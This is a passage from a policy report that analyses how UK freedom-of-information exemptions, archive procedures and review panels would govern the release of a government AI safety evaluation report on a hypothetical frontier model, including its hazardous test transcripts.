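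Section 22A suits the test questions better. Parliament added it in 2014 to protect continuing research. The authority must plan to publish a report of the research, but the report need not include the requested information. AISI could argue that its testing is one long research programme, with the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as its first public analysis. Releasing questions that it still uses would damage the programme, because developers could train their models on them. Once AISI retired a set of questions, this argument would no longer apply and the questions could be released. That would be a sensible point to end an embargo, but the Act sets no time limit on section 22A. If AISI never retired its questions, it would have to release them only if the public interest test favoured disclosure.

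### Transcripts and weaknesses

National security is the most natural ground for withholding Kestrel's biology transcripts. According to the ICO's *Section 24*, withholding must be reasonably necessary, meaning more than useful but less than absolutely essential. The threat to the UK need not be direct or immediate. For the cyber transcripts, the ICO's *Section 24* confirms that national security includes protection from cyberattacks that widely disrupt public services.

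A 2011 case about nuclear weapons raised a problem similar to that of the biology transcripts. Peter Burt asked the Ministry of Defence for a report by British officials who had visited an enriched uranium facility in the United States. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions, accepted that someone could combine the report's technical details with other information to work out how to build a nuclear device. Burt argued that the report would help people understand the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, but the withheld pages described only the American plant.

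A requester would have a better argument for Kestrel's transcripts, because they are the main evidence for AISI's finding and the public has an interest in checking it, but this would probably not be enough. In a case about government directions on searching airline passengers, Philip Kalman argued that people should be able to read rules they could be prosecuted for obstructing. The tribunal accepted this point but still ruled against disclosure, because a successful attack on an aircraft would be so terrible that even a low risk of helping one weighed heavily. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a biological weapon.

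A minister can also sign a certificate stating that the national security exemption applies, even to documents that do not exist yet, so one certificate could cover every weapons transcript that AISI produces. The certificate would be conclusive proof that the exemption applied, but AISI would still have to weigh the public interest in each case.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) shows how DSIT has used this exemption. Someone had asked for reports on the 2024 general election that a contractor, Crisp Thinking, had written for the department's team on online disinformation. DSIT had deleted all but one of them under its retention policy. It refused to release the remaining report and maintained, after an internal review, that it could not redact the report safely. During the ICO's investigation, DSIT released the report with redactions. It also disclosed that the team had referred ten items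 to social media companies in June 2024, a figure it had previously withheld on national security grounds.

The ICO read the full report and accepted the remaining redactions. DSIT gave some of its reasons in confidence, so outsiders cannot judge those. The same would probably happen with an AISI report. Officials might withhold all of it at first, and an outside reviewer could get much of it released, but the public would have to trust the reviewer about the rest.

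For the biology transcripts, the Cabinet Office could also cite section 38, which covers information whose disclosure would endanger someone's physical or mental health or safety. The ICO used to treat "endanger" as a form of prejudice, but since March 2024 it has treated it as a separate test. Closures on this ground can be very long. In a case that reached the Upper Tribunal, The National Archives refused a request under section 38 for a Foreign Office file it had received in 2015 with an agreement to keep the file closed for 92 years. It later added national security as a second ground.

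The law enforcement exemption would cover the weakness in Kestrel's safeguards that Northmoor has not fixed, because publication would help criminals get past them. It probably would not cover the fixed weakness unless other companies' models had the same flaw. The exemption can last a hundred years, but nobody is likely to be running Kestrel by then.

Section 23 covers anything that a listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to such a body, as the Upper Tribunal set out in *FCDO v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others (Sections 23 and 24)* (2021). The authority does not have to show any harm. AISI is not on the list, but GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is. If GCHQ had written twenty of Kestrel's cyber questions, AISI could withhold those twenty without considering whether they were dangerous. The two security exemptions cannot both apply to the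 same information, but the ICO allows an authority to cite them as alternatives. A refusal in that form does not reveal whether an intelligence agency was involved.

### The finding and the scores

The overall finding on Kestrel is the safest part of the report to release, but officials could still withhold it as policy advice. Section 35 is class-based, so they would not have to show any harm. If ministers were deciding whether to restrict models like Kestrel, AISI's finding could fall within section 35. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO let the Home Office withhold information about its evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications, partly on this ground. The Home Office was testing tools for its own use, which ties the evaluation closely to policy. AISI's work is less closely tied to policy if it routinely tests every new model.

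If section 35 did not apply, the Cabinet Office could try section 36, which covers the conduct of public affairs. For a government department, a minister gives an opinion on whether disclosure would be likely to do harm. The ICO and the tribunals check only whether that opinion is reasonable, then weigh the public interest separately.

*UKRI v (1) ICO and (2) Kirkham* (2026), an Upper Tribunal case, is a close parallel for the score tables. A research council, now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had scored university training centres partway through their funding. Reuben Kirkham asked for the scores and the feedback. The council's chief executive gave a one-sentence opinion: "I am sure that we should apply Section 36 to this case". The First-tier Tribunal accepted this as reasonable but found that publication would have done "minimal harm" and ordered disclosure. In April 2026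 the Upper Tribunal agreed. Judge Church held that tribunals must give such opinions appropriate consideration but need not defer to them, and that this one deserved very little weight.

AISI would be scoring private companies that take part voluntarily, so a minister could argue that publication would drive them away. That would be a stronger case than the research council made, but the access disputes of September 2026 would be poor evidence for it.

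### Did AISI obtain its results from Northmoor?

Companies might prefer section 41, on information provided in confidence, because it is absolute and has no end date. *How do you apply section 41?*, from the ICO, explains that the authority must have obtained the information from another person, who must be likely to win a claim for breach of confidence if the authority disclosed it. For commercial information, a successful claim has three elements:

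- the information is confidential in nature, so it is neither trivial nor public knowledge
- the owner shared it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it secret
- the authority's disclosure is unauthorised and would harm the owner

Northmoor's account of its computing power and filters meets the first two, and the third if competitors could still use the information. AISI's test results are harder to place because the ICO considers that section 41 usually does not cover information an authority has produced itself. In a case about a report NHS England had written using data from local health bodies, the ICO decided that NHS England had obtained the data from those bodies, but not its own conclusions. By that reasoning, AISI did not obtain its overall finding from Northmoor, and probably not its scores either.

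Northmoor could reply that AISI only recorded information that belonged to Northmoor. The ICO accepts that section 41 can cover an authority's own record of confidential information, such as a doctor's notes on a patient's symptoms or a hospital's X-ray. The doctor decides what to look for and the hospital produces the image, but both record information about the patient. Similarly, AISI's staff chose the questions, but the answers came from Northmoor's model.

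The comparison works better for the transcripts, which consist largely of Kestrel's own words, than for the scores, which depend on AISI's questions and marking. It is imperfect even for the transcripts, because Northmoor did not tell AISI what Kestrel would answer and may not have known. No tribunal appears to have decided who provides the output of an AI model under test. If an authority's analysis would reveal an outsider's confidential information and the two cannot be separated, the ICO treats both as coming from the outsider. AISI's description of how it got past Kestrel's filters might therefore count as coming from Northmoor if it revealed how Northmoor had built them.

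Northmoor and AISI could not make all results exempt just by agreeing that they were confidential. The ICO's *What else do you need to consider?* quotes a tribunal's warning that the exemption does not let an authority exempt information this way. Marking a document "confidential" is not enough either. The Home Office marked a report by its drugs advisers that way but failed to protect it, because the advisers' terms of reference called for openness and nobody explained why this report was different.

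Northmoor's name might be better protected than its scores. In 2014 the Court of Appeal ruled that a department had obtained companies' names from the companies themselves when they applied for licences to export to Iran. If Northmoor had submitted Kestrel on the understanding that AISI would not reveal the submission, AISI might be able to withhold that information. AISI's colour codes of May 2024 could have had a legal basis of this kind, although AISI did not give one.

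An authority can breach a confidence if it would have a public interest defence in court, but that defence is much harder to establish than the ordinary public interest test is to win. By default, the authority should keep the confidence, and the Upper Tribunal held in Kirkham's case that the reason for breaking it must be "exceptional". Kirkham had also asked for the material the universities had submitted for their reviews. The Upper Tribunal found that the lower tribunal had applied the wrong test to these documents and sent that part of the case back.

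Correcting a misleading public statement can justify a breach of confidence. The ICO gives the hypothetical example of a police force that calls a new breathalyser incredibly accurate when the supplier's confidential papers cast doubt on this. If Northmoor's confidential annex contradicted what the government had told the public about Kestrel's filters, a journalist would have a similar argument for disclosure. The ICO also accepts that telling a limited audience, such as a regulator, may serve the public interest better than telling everyone.

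Section 44 would probably add no protection, because AISI tests models by agreement and no AI statute forbids it to publish the results. But if a compulsory reporting law included a duty of confidentiality, section 44 could protect every report in full, including its findings.

### Speeding up rivals

Northmoor could also object, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, that the company annex would help other developers build powerful models sooner. This objection involves both a loss to Northmoor and a danger to the public, which the Act treats separately.

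The loss falls under section 43. The design of Kestrel's filters might be a trade secret, but according to the ICO's guidance, even trade secrets are subject to the public interest test.

The Cabinet Office could not guess at the harm to Northmoor. According to Pinsent Masons' *Privacy watchdog issues guidance on FOI exemptions*, the ICO expects an authority to ask the company where possible. Northmoor's answer would have to be specific. In a case that Solicitors Journal describes, the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to withhold the names of organisations that took people on unpaid work placements, arguing that businesses would lose customers and charities would lose donations. The ICO and the First-tier Tribunal agreed that this would be commercial harm, but found too little evidence that publishing the names would cause it. By contrast, the ICO (2025) allowed DSIT to use sections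 36 and 43 to withhold information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment.

A single figure for the computing power used to train Kestrel would probably not help a rival much, especially if engineers could already estimate it, but a detailed training method would. Northmoor would have to say which rival could use the method and how that would harm Northmoor.

The danger to the public does not count under section 43, because more powerful AI arriving too soon is not a commercial harm. The Cabinet Office could not add that danger later when weighing the public interest, because under the ICO's guidance on future publication, arguments for maintaining an exemption must relate to the interest it protects. A requester might even argue that more competition would benefit the public.

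The Cabinet Office would therefore have to use section 24 and show how disclosing the annex could threaten the UK. It might argue that a developer with links to a hostile state could read how Northmoor trained Kestrel, save several months of work, and produce a model good at hacking before British hospitals were ready for it. Each step would need to be a real possibility. The threat would be harder to show than in Burt's case, where the nuclear report described part of the process of making weapons material, because a training method yields a general-purpose product that most buyers use for ordinary work. It would be harder still if the likely beneficiary were an American company that already gives AISI access to its models.

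Information might also be withheld to protect cooperation with an ally. Burt's case depended partly on the risk that the United States would stop cooperating with Britain on nuclear weapons if Britain released details of an American plant. The White House was willing to interrupt AISI's access to American models in September 2026, so a minister could plausibly argue that publishing the annex would put American cooperation with AISI at risk. The information would then be protected because an ally objected to its release, whether or not releasing it would speed anyone up.

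The Act is a poor fit for the argument about rivals. Section 43 covers the company's loss but not the danger to the public, which section 24 covers only when it threatens the UK. A law written for AI reports could include a separate ground for withholding information that would materially speed up the development of dangerous models. That ground should expire after perhaps a year or two, because rivals catch up and companies would otherwise be tempted to use it to withhold anything embarrassing.

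### What expiry would open

The next table gives the most likely grounds for withholding each part of the report when AISI has just finished it, and those that would remain thirty years later if the government relied only on the passage of time.

| Part | January 2027 | January 2057 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall finding | Policy advice | None |
| Score tables | Future publication, if AISI has committed to it | None |
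| Test questions and method | Continuing research | Continuing research, if AISI still uses the questions |
| Cyber transcripts | National security and law enforcement | Both, if the attacks still work |
| Biology transcripts | National security, and health and safety | Both |
| Unfixed weakness | Law enforcement | Law enforcement, if anyone still uses a model with the flaw |
| Company information | Confidence and commercial interests | Confidence, if disclosure would still harm Northmoor |

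Expiry would release the parts that were never very dangerous, but far too late. In the earlier illustration, the scores were due for release after eight months and the company information after sixteen, but the government could cite the exemption for public affairs until the end of 2046 and the commercial exemption until the end of 2056. Northmoor might keep some protection even then, because the duty of confidence has no end date. It would have to show, though, that a thirty-year-old training method still had commercial value.

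Expiry alone would never open the most hazardous pages, and it shouldn't, because the biology transcripts would be as dangerous as ever. But these exemptions do not make secrecy permanent, because the Cabinet Office would have to show, whenever someone asked, that withholding the pages was still reasonably necessary. Withholding an attack that worked only on 2026 software would stop being necessary long before 2057, and a review would lead to its release if someone checked.

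The Act's end dates are therefore of little use for AI evaluations, and a custodian could adopt its tests of harm without the dates.

### Released to everyone or to no one

Under the Act, officials cannot release information only to people who can be trusted with it. The ICO's section 41 guidance quotes the High Court's explanation that once an authority has answered a request, "the information is in the public domain". Officials have to treat a biosecurity researcher and someone planning a poisoning alike. They cannot make the researcher read the transcripts in a locked room or sign an undertaking.

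This leads to worse decisions whether the transcripts are withheld or released. If they are too dangerous to release to everyone, the Act gives the researcher no right to see them, even though an independent check would be valuable. A reviewer who wanted to give them to the researcher could do so under the Act only by releasing them to the poisoner too.

AISI can still share a report voluntarily outside the Act if no other duty prevents it, and doing so need not weaken a later refusal. The High Court found that the then Prince of Wales's travel journals were still confidential after he had sent copies to selected friends, because he had marked them private. AISI could likewise show Northmoor's annex to vetted experts, with Northmoor's consent, and still withhold it from the public. A promise to share a report with a restricted group would not bring it under section 22, however, because such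 sharing is not publication. A custodian for AI reports would need a separate power to admit approved readers, similar to the Frontier Model Forum's second tier, because the exemption test covers only public release.

### Harmless pieces and missing evidence

A document that is harmless alone can become dangerous when combined with others, which British officials call the mosaic effect. Under most exemptions, the ICO considers what someone could learn by combining the requested information with what is already public. For national security, it also considers information that terrorists may already have or could obtain. The Metropolitan Police used this kind of argument to resist a request for the annual cost of protecting the royal family, fearing that the figure would help terrorists work out which members were most vulnerable.

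The Kestrel report would be especially prone to this problem because its parts would come out at different times. A reviewer might approve the scores in 2027, the company information in 2028 and some cyber transcripts in 2029. Each release could be safe on its own, but together they might show which kind of attack Kestrel was best at carrying out and how its filters had failed to stop it. Each reviewer should start with everything already public, including earlier releases from the same report and from reports on similar models.

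The mosaic argument can also excuse almost any refusal, since nearly every fact would be useful to someone with the right other facts. The person who requested the Crisp Thinking report complained that DSIT's mosaic arguments were broad and generic. The ICO still accepted the redactions, but the full arguments were confidential. A stricter custodian could require the evaluator to name the other information that would make a withheld fact useful.

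An authority cannot easily take back something it has published. In an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal about Home Office reports, the ICO defended its decision that the reports were exempt on national security grounds, except for the titles of reports that were already public. AISI would therefore need to consider what even a title could reveal when combined with information released later, before publishing it in a catalogue.

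Redaction avoids some of these dangers but can remove the evidence readers need. Suppose AISI released Kestrel's score on 200 questions but removed the questions, the answers and most of the method. The journalist could report the score but could not tell whether the questions were hard, the markers were strict or Kestrel's "correct" answers would work in a laboratory. The Cabinet Office would have complied with the Act, which entitles people to whatever information is not exempt, even if that is too little to test the conclusion.

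A case about a mental health unit in North Wales suggests a partial remedy. The ICO had ordered the health board to publish an investigator's report on poor care there. Someone then asked for the full statements that staff had given the investigator. In 2022 the First-tier Tribunal let the board withhold them, partly because the report was independent, quoted the staff at length and dealt fairly with their concerns. AISI could similarly publish harmless extracts from Kestrel's transcripts with its finding.

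But the investigator in North Wales was independent of the staff and managers whose conduct was in question. AISI would be choosing extracts to support its own conclusion, so an outsider who has read every transcript should confirm that the extracts are representative. The Act does not require this, so a custodian's rules would have to.

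## Who decides when the term ends

The National Archives keeps closed records but does not have full power to open them. When someone asks for a record, the archive decides whether an exemption applies, but the department that created the record usually decides whether the public interest favours release.

### How section 66 divides the decision

Suppose the Cabinet Office transfers AISI's report on Kestrel to the archive in 2046 with several parts closed, and a historian asks for those parts in 2048. Under section 66 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, the request would go through the following steps.

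1. The archive consults the responsible authority, here the Cabinet Office.
2. The archive decides whether an exemption applies. If none does, it must release the information, whatever the Cabinet Office thinks.
3. If an absolute exemption applies, the archive can refuse the request without anyone weighing the public interest.
4. If only qualified exemptions apply, the Cabinet Office weighs the public interest.
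5. If the Cabinet Office favours release, the archive releases the information. If it favours refusal, it must first consult the Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport, who is now responsible for public records.

The archive would decide whether national security still required the cyber transcripts to be kept secret. The Cabinet Office would then decide whether that need outweighed the public interest in disclosure. The archive could refuse to release Northmoor's company information without the Cabinet Office's agreement if the absolute exemption for confidences applied.

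In its explanatory notes on Part VI of the Act, the government justifies the fourth step by saying that the responsible authority has "the knowledge and expertise" to weigh the public interest. For an AI report, that is a better reason to give the department the second step, which belongs to the archive, because technical expertise matters most in deciding whether a transcript could still help an attacker. Deciding how much the public would gain from reading the transcript depends less on knowing about hacking, and AISI would have a stake in the answer.

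The Advisory Council carries out the Secretary of State's part in the fifth step. Its chair is the Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), which includes the Council's report, describes panels of three members who take up to 20 requests at a time. The department gives the panel a new assessment of the arguments that accounts for any changes since the last review. Members can ask for more detail, and they routinely finish within one working day. A panel that spent eight hours on 20 requests would have an average of 24 minutes for each.

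A panel can object to a refusal but cannot block it, because the Act only requires the department to consult. The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives (2023) noted in its September minutes that departments were sometimes slow even to answer panels' questions, and that writing to them formally might help.

Panels also have no role when a refusal depends only on absolute exemptions. The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives' *Public Minutes of the 19 May 2025 Advisory Council Meeting* (2025) record members asking whether they should have information about such cases in which the archive had reclosed an open record. If the archive withheld Northmoor's annex only because it was given in confidence, no panel would consider it.

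### What the Council's challenges achieve

In 2025-26, panels considered 680 cases and substantively challenged 68 of them. As a result, six cases opened in full and 13 in part. Those 19 cases are less than 3 per cent of the total, but this is not the archive's overall release rate, because panels see only proposed refusals and not the requests that the archive or the department had already agreed to grant.

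Panels most often challenged the exemption for international relations (32 times), followed by the one for physical and mental health (21 times). The international relations exemption could well come up for reports on American models. The published list includes no challenges to the national security exemption, the most likely ground for withholding Kestrel's transcripts. Panels may have seen few cases that relied on that exemption, but the Council does not publish the number.

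Challenges have become less common. The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives' *22nd Annual Report 2024-25* records 117 challenges in 820 cases for 2023-24. Departments may have become better at applying the exemptions, or panels may have become less demanding. Council members inspected a selection of files in spring 2024 and were satisfied that departments had applied the exemptions appropriately in those files.

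The Council intervenes more often before transfer, when a department first asks to close a record. In 2025-26 it considered 4,230 such applications and queried 966.

| Result of the query | Applications |
|---|---|
| Council accepted the department's clarification | 374 |
| Department amended the application and the Council accepted it | 315 |
| Department withdrew the application | 63 |
| Still outstanding | 214 |

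Departments changed or withdrew 378 applications, about 9 per cent of the total, after the Council questioned them. The published figures do not separate shortened closures from corrected forms, so some of the changes may have been minor. Still, the figures suggest that an AI scheme should have its reviewer examine the proposed term both when the evaluator deposits the report and when the term ends.

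The National Archives' *Triennial Review Lord Chancellor's Advisory Council on National Records and Archives* (2014) provides one older sign that panels make sound decisions. It found that, since panels began in 2005, the Information Commissioner or a tribunal had only once ordered the release of information kept closed on a panel's recommendation. But requesters challenge few refusals, and those who do have not seen the withheld pages.

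### Four years over one file

A requester can ask the archive to reconsider its refusal, then complain to the Information Commissioner, then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. A further appeal on a point of law goes to the Upper Tribunal. The Foreign Office file with the 92-year closure went through all of these stages.

The file concerned the security vetting of a member of the Foreign Office and covered 1951 to 1980. It belonged to a series about Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, British diplomats who spied for the Soviet Union. According to the Upper Tribunal's *AL v ICO, The FCO and The National Archives* (2020), Andrew Lownie asked for the file in January 2016. The archive consulted the Foreign Office and the Advisory Council, then refused on health and safety grounds. It later added national security as a ground. The Commissioner upheld the health and safety ground in March 2017 and did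 not examine the national security ground.

When Lownie appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, the archive and the Foreign Office added a third ground for withholding the file, that it related to a security body. The tribunal heard some of the evidence without Lownie or his lawyer and gave them a summary. It then told the government to work out in detail how each exemption applied. While doing this, the government found about 30 pages it could release with redactions.

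The tribunal rejected the health and safety ground, which the Commissioner had accepted, but agreed that the rest of the file related to a security body. Because the file was a historical record held at the archive, the tribunal still had to weigh the public interest. It noted that much about Burgess and Maclean was already public and decided that the need to protect the work of the security bodies outweighed a "modest" public interest in disclosure.

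Lownie's lawyer told the Upper Tribunal that officials had reviewed the file nine times without noticing that this exemption applied. He also pointed to two other vetting files that had become public without evidence of the predicted harm. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal on 28 January 2020. Judge Markus accepted that earlier reviewers might have overlooked the exemption because they were focusing on other exemptions. The lower tribunal had reason to take particular care because the other files had been released, but it did not have to treat this file the same way.

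Officials first withheld the file on a ground that failed, but the tribunals found that most of it should stay closed for another reason. A reviewer of AI reports should therefore consider every possible ground, not just the one the evaluator cites. The 30 pages also show why it is useful to make the government justify secrecy in detail, even when the requester loses.

The case took just over four years. Kestrel's scores would be long out of date by the end of a similar appeal, so the first decision on an AI report with a short embargo would usually be the only one that mattered.

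An appeal over a Kestrel transcript could also be technically difficult. In *The National Archives v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal described its task as a "full merits review", in which it can make its own findings of fact. It would therefore have to decide for itself whether an attack still worked, and most of the experts giving evidence might come from the government.

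### When a minister disagrees

The government can sometimes override the Commissioner or a tribunal. A section of the Act's *Part IV Enforcement* lets a Cabinet minister or the Attorney General cancel an order to disclose information by signing a certificate within 20 working days. The certificate must state that the signatory believes, on reasonable grounds, that the authority was entitled to refuse. The signatory must put a copy before Parliament and normally give the requester reasons. Nothing in the section stops the Cabinet minister responsible for AISI from signing a certificate to keep one of its reports secret.

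The official note *Exception from duty to comply with decision notice or enforcement notice* adds that a certificate can protect only exempt information. A minister can therefore use one to reject a tribunal's view of the public interest, but not to withhold information that is not exempt.

Ministers have used the power sparingly. RPC's *Freedom of information* (2014) counts six uses from 2009 to early 2014, on subjects such as the legal case for the Iraq war and the HS2 railway. The Attorney General also used it to block the release of letters that the then Prince of Wales had written to government departments. Panopticon's *Why Evans gets the spiders* describes how the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, by five to two, that this use of the power was unlawful. A minister who tried to override a decision about Kestrel could expect a similar challenge.

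The override applies to government departments and to other authorities that a minister has designated. It would not apply to an independent AI custodian outside government unless a minister designated the custodian. Parliament would have to decide whether to exempt the custodian, because ministers could not then use the override to stop a release they thought dangerous.

Enforcement is another weakness of the Act. In a different case, the Upper Tribunal pointed out that nobody can force an authority to comply with its duty to disclose, although a court can punish it for refusing. An AI custodian with its own copy of the report could avoid this problem by publishing it directly.

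### What happens if nobody acts

A record can be opened after a request, on its release date, or after a re-review. The department gives The National Archives either a release date or a re-review date for the record. If everyone then forgets about the record, it opens if it has a release date but stays closed if it has a re-review date.

| Occasion | Who has to act | Result if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
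| Request during closure | Someone who wants to read the record asks for it | It stays closed |
| Release date | A department that wants more time applies before the date | It opens |
| Re-review date | The department reconsiders the case for release | It stays closed |

An application for more time must explain why the information is still sensitive, and for historical records the Council reviews it in the same way as the first application. A department can also lift a restriction early if it is no longer needed, after consulting any other bodies that took part in the sensitivity review.

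Suppose the only AISI official who remembers Kestrel's scores leaves in August 2027, a month before the date set for them, and nobody takes over the work. If that is a release date, the scores still become public in September, but if it is a re-review date, they could stay secret for years without anyone deciding that they should. Publishing them by mistake would do little harm, so they should have a release date.

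The biology transcripts should never open by default, so they need a re-review date. The custodian could discourage delay in other ways, such as by marking the review as overdue in the public catalogue and requiring a panel to meet within 30 days. Kestrel's cyber transcripts should probably have a re-review date too, since the estimate of how quickly they become harmless could be wrong. The weakness in Kestrel's safeguards should have a release date, like the software flaws that Project Zero reports.

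The default also affects who has to make the case. If the pages have a release date, AISI or Northmoor has to explain why they should stay closed, and both know what the pages contain. If nobody carries out a re-review, an outsider has to request the pages without having read them.

A company could delay a release by applying for an extension on the last day and then answering questions slowly. An AI scheme could require applications three months in advance and keep the pages closed for no more than 30 days after the release date while the review is completed. The panel would need the power to extend that limit itself for dangerous transcripts.

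### Who would review a two-year embargo?

The Council's ordinary remit does not cover this work. The National Archives' *About the Advisory Council* describes the Council's role as advising on public records more than 20 years old, so a panel would not normally see a request for the Kestrel report until 2047, even if the archive had held it since 2027.

The legal duty to consult before refusing disclosure depends on where the report is held. If a department still holds a historical record, section 65 requires it to consult the Secretary of State before refusing a request on qualified grounds alone. Section 66 imposes a similar duty for records at the archive, whether or not they are historical.

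| Where the Kestrel report is | Who decides whether an exemption applies | Who weighs the public interest | Whom the Cabinet Office must consult before refusing on qualified grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's files, 2028 | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | Nobody under these sections |
| The archive, 2028 | The archive | Cabinet Office | Secretary of State, but not through an ordinary Council panel |
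| AISI's files, 2048 | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | Secretary of State |
| The archive, 2048 | The archive | Cabinet Office | Secretary of State, through a Council panel |

Transferring the report early would therefore involve an outside minister almost twenty years sooner, but that minister would have no established panel to consult. The Council can advise on any subject the Secretary of State refers to it, so it could perhaps consider one Kestrel request as a special case, but a regular supply of AI reports would need a permanent reviewer.

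The Council's members would also need help with the science, because the Council was not set up to judge whether an AI model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Members have included archivists, academics, lawyers, journalists and former senior civil servants. Some know about security. *Four Members reappointed to the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives* lists, for example, Martin Howard, a former director for cyber policy at GCHQ.

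### The evaluator, the custodian or a panel

An AI scheme could give the decision to the organisation that produced the report, to the custodian or to an independent panel. The table compares these options, assuming the panel includes technical, security and public members.

| | Organisation that produced the report | Custodian alone | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the tests and the model best | Knows records and information law; would have to hire technical staff | Can cover all three, if suitable people will serve |
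| Clearance | Its staff have already seen the report | A small permanent team could get clearance | Every member needs clearance, which limits recruitment |
| Independence | Weakest, since release may embarrass it or cost it money | Stronger, if the evaluator does not control its budget or appointments | Strongest, if members have no ties to the evaluator, the developer or its rivals |
| Speed | Fast when it wants to be | Fast for routine cases | Slower, because members must arrange to meet and read the material |

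If AISI or Northmoor took the department's role under section 66, the body with the most to lose from release would weigh the public interest. Suppose that in 2028 criminals use Kestrel to attack a hospital, and the closed cyber transcripts show that AISI saw the model carry out the same kind of attack in December 2026. AISI and Northmoor would then have their strongest reasons to keep the transcripts closed just when the public had its strongest reason to read them. The *Triennial Review* praised the Council for preventing departments from being their own "judge and jury".

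AISI might sometimes have the opposite bias. It could want to publish a striking result to prove its testing was useful, and might then give too little weight to Northmoor's losses or to a danger outside its expertise. Either way, its evidence would be essential, but someone else should decide.

Under the present law, the archive might have to decide alone on a report that Northmoor deposited itself, because section 66 covers only public records. Its staff may lack the skills for this. In the 2026 case, the archive told the First-tier Tribunal that the people who write its research reports on sensitive records are junior civil servants with no formal training as archivists. They may be able to check whether a file names a living person, but they could not be expected to assess a cyberattack.

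The archive can expand quickly if it has the money. The team that handles its information requests grew from three people in 2021 to 70 in March 2026, mainly to deal with military service records. An AI custodian could hire biologists and security researchers in the same way. It would still have an incentive to be too cautious, because people would blame it for releasing a transcript that someone misused, but hardly anyone would notice if it kept a harmless one closed.

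The *Triennial Review*, written by archive staff, rejected moving the Council's work into the archive as a conflict of interest, since the Council also advises on the archive's own work. One department expected that the government would need a separate appeals process after such a move. The review also rejected a merger with the Information Commissioner's Office, which would have had to judge complaints about its own decisions. An AI scheme should likewise keep appeals separate from the first decision.

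### How a mixed panel could work

For Kestrel, a panel might have five members: a specialist in biological or cyber risks, an expert in testing AI models, a former security official, a retired judge as chair, and a member of the public with relevant experience, such as running a hospital. The first three would report in writing on what harm release could cause and how likely it was. All five would then weigh that harm against the public interest, so that the technical experts would not make the final judgement alone.

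Every member of an AI panel would have to read the same pages, because if only the security official could see the most sensitive transcript, the others would have to rely on that official's account when they voted. Members of the Advisory Council already undergo security checks, and some may need further checks to read particular papers. The council's panels work remotely, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's recruitment notice, *Advisory Council on National Records and Archives*, but an AI panel would have to read the biology transcripts in a secure room.

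Finding independent experts would be harder than arranging the room. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for a developer or for AISI. Someone with ties to Northmoor's rivals would also have a conflict, because those rivals could benefit from the company annex. Advisory Council members declare their interests and step aside from cases that affect them. The AI scheme could adopt the same rule and keep a pool of perhaps 20 people, so that it could still fill a panel after several had stepped aside.

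The voting rule for each part could depend on whether that part is released or stays closed by default. If a part had a release date, three of the five members would have to vote to extend the closure. For the biology transcripts, the scheme might require four votes for release, because publication is irreversible. Two cautious members could then block release, but only until the next review. The four-vote rule would be stricter than the Freedom of Information Act, which favours disclosure when the public interests for and against it are equally balanced.

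The panel should publish its reasons, with any dangerous details in a confidential annex. In the 2026 case, the archive argued that its junior staff would be less frank if the public could read their reports. The First-tier Tribunal was not persuaded, because none of the staff had given evidence, the archive could remove their names, and reports without proper reasons would only lead to more questions. Members of an AI panel might worry about threats if they voted to release hazardous material, so the panel could reasonably publish the vote without showing how each member voted.

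A panel of this kind need not be slow or expensive. AISI has tested more than 30 systems in about two years, so one report per system would mean roughly 15 reports a year. If five members spent five days on each report at the Advisory Council's rate of £386 a day, their fees would come to about £145,000 a year, compared with £106,397 for the Council in 2025-26. Specialists might want more, and staff, clearance and secure rooms would cost extra.

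AISI or Northmoor would have to apply by June 2027 to extend the embargo on Kestrel's scores. The technical members could report in July, and the full panel could decide in August, in time for the September release date. If neither applied, the custodian would publish the scores without a meeting.

The panel would also need more power than the Advisory Council has. If it could only advise, AISI could refuse to release an embarrassing report, so the panel's decisions should bind the evaluator and the custodian. Northmoor and AISI could have 20 working days to appeal before any release, since an appeal could not undo publication. Requesters should be able to appeal against refusals too. If ministers insisted on being able to overrule the panel on national security grounds, they should have to tell Parliament each time they did so, as they do under the present Act.

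## Renewals, backlogs and records closed again

A panel with binding powers can still fail if nobody brings it the report on time, or if it grants one extension after another. Government archives in Britain and the United States have long faced both problems. British archivists have also opened files and later wanted to close them again.

### Asking for more time

In 2025-26 the Advisory Council considered 1,132 applications from public bodies to keep records past the twenty-year transfer deadline. It queried 306 of them, and the applicants withdrew nine. The table gives three years of figures from The National Archives.

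| Applications | 2023-24 | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered | 670 | 1,076 | 1,132 |
| Queried | 257 | 209 | 306 |
| Accepted after clarification or amendment | 236 | 179 | 201 |
| Withdrawn after challenge | 10 | 23 | 9 |
| Outstanding | 11 | 7 | 96 |

Applications rose by more than two-thirds in two years, while the share that applicants withdrew stayed below 3 per cent. The Council may have more influence than the low withdrawal rate suggests, because an amendment could be anything from a corrected form to a much shorter period. The figures also don't separate first applications from renewals.

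They combine two very different reasons for wanting more time. Some departments have read a record and think it is still too sensitive to transfer, while others have a backlog and may not know whether the record is sensitive, because they have not finished selecting, checking or preparing it. According to The National Archives, a department with a backlog must satisfy the Council that it has the resources to clear it by a stated date, and the approval lasts only as long as that should take.

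The Council can test a claim of sensitivity by asking for reasons. It has much less leverage over a backlog, because refusing the department's request would put the department in breach of the Public Records Act without getting any files read.

Suppose AISI asks in January 2029 to keep Kestrel's cyber transcripts closed for two more years. If its testers have tried the attacks on current software and found that they still work, a panel can assess that evidence. But AISI might say only that its testers have been too busy to check, which is quite likely because a new model will usually seem more urgent than an old report. An AI scheme should make applicants state which reason they are relying on, and should grant much shorter extensions for a backlog.

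### The Foreign Office's queue

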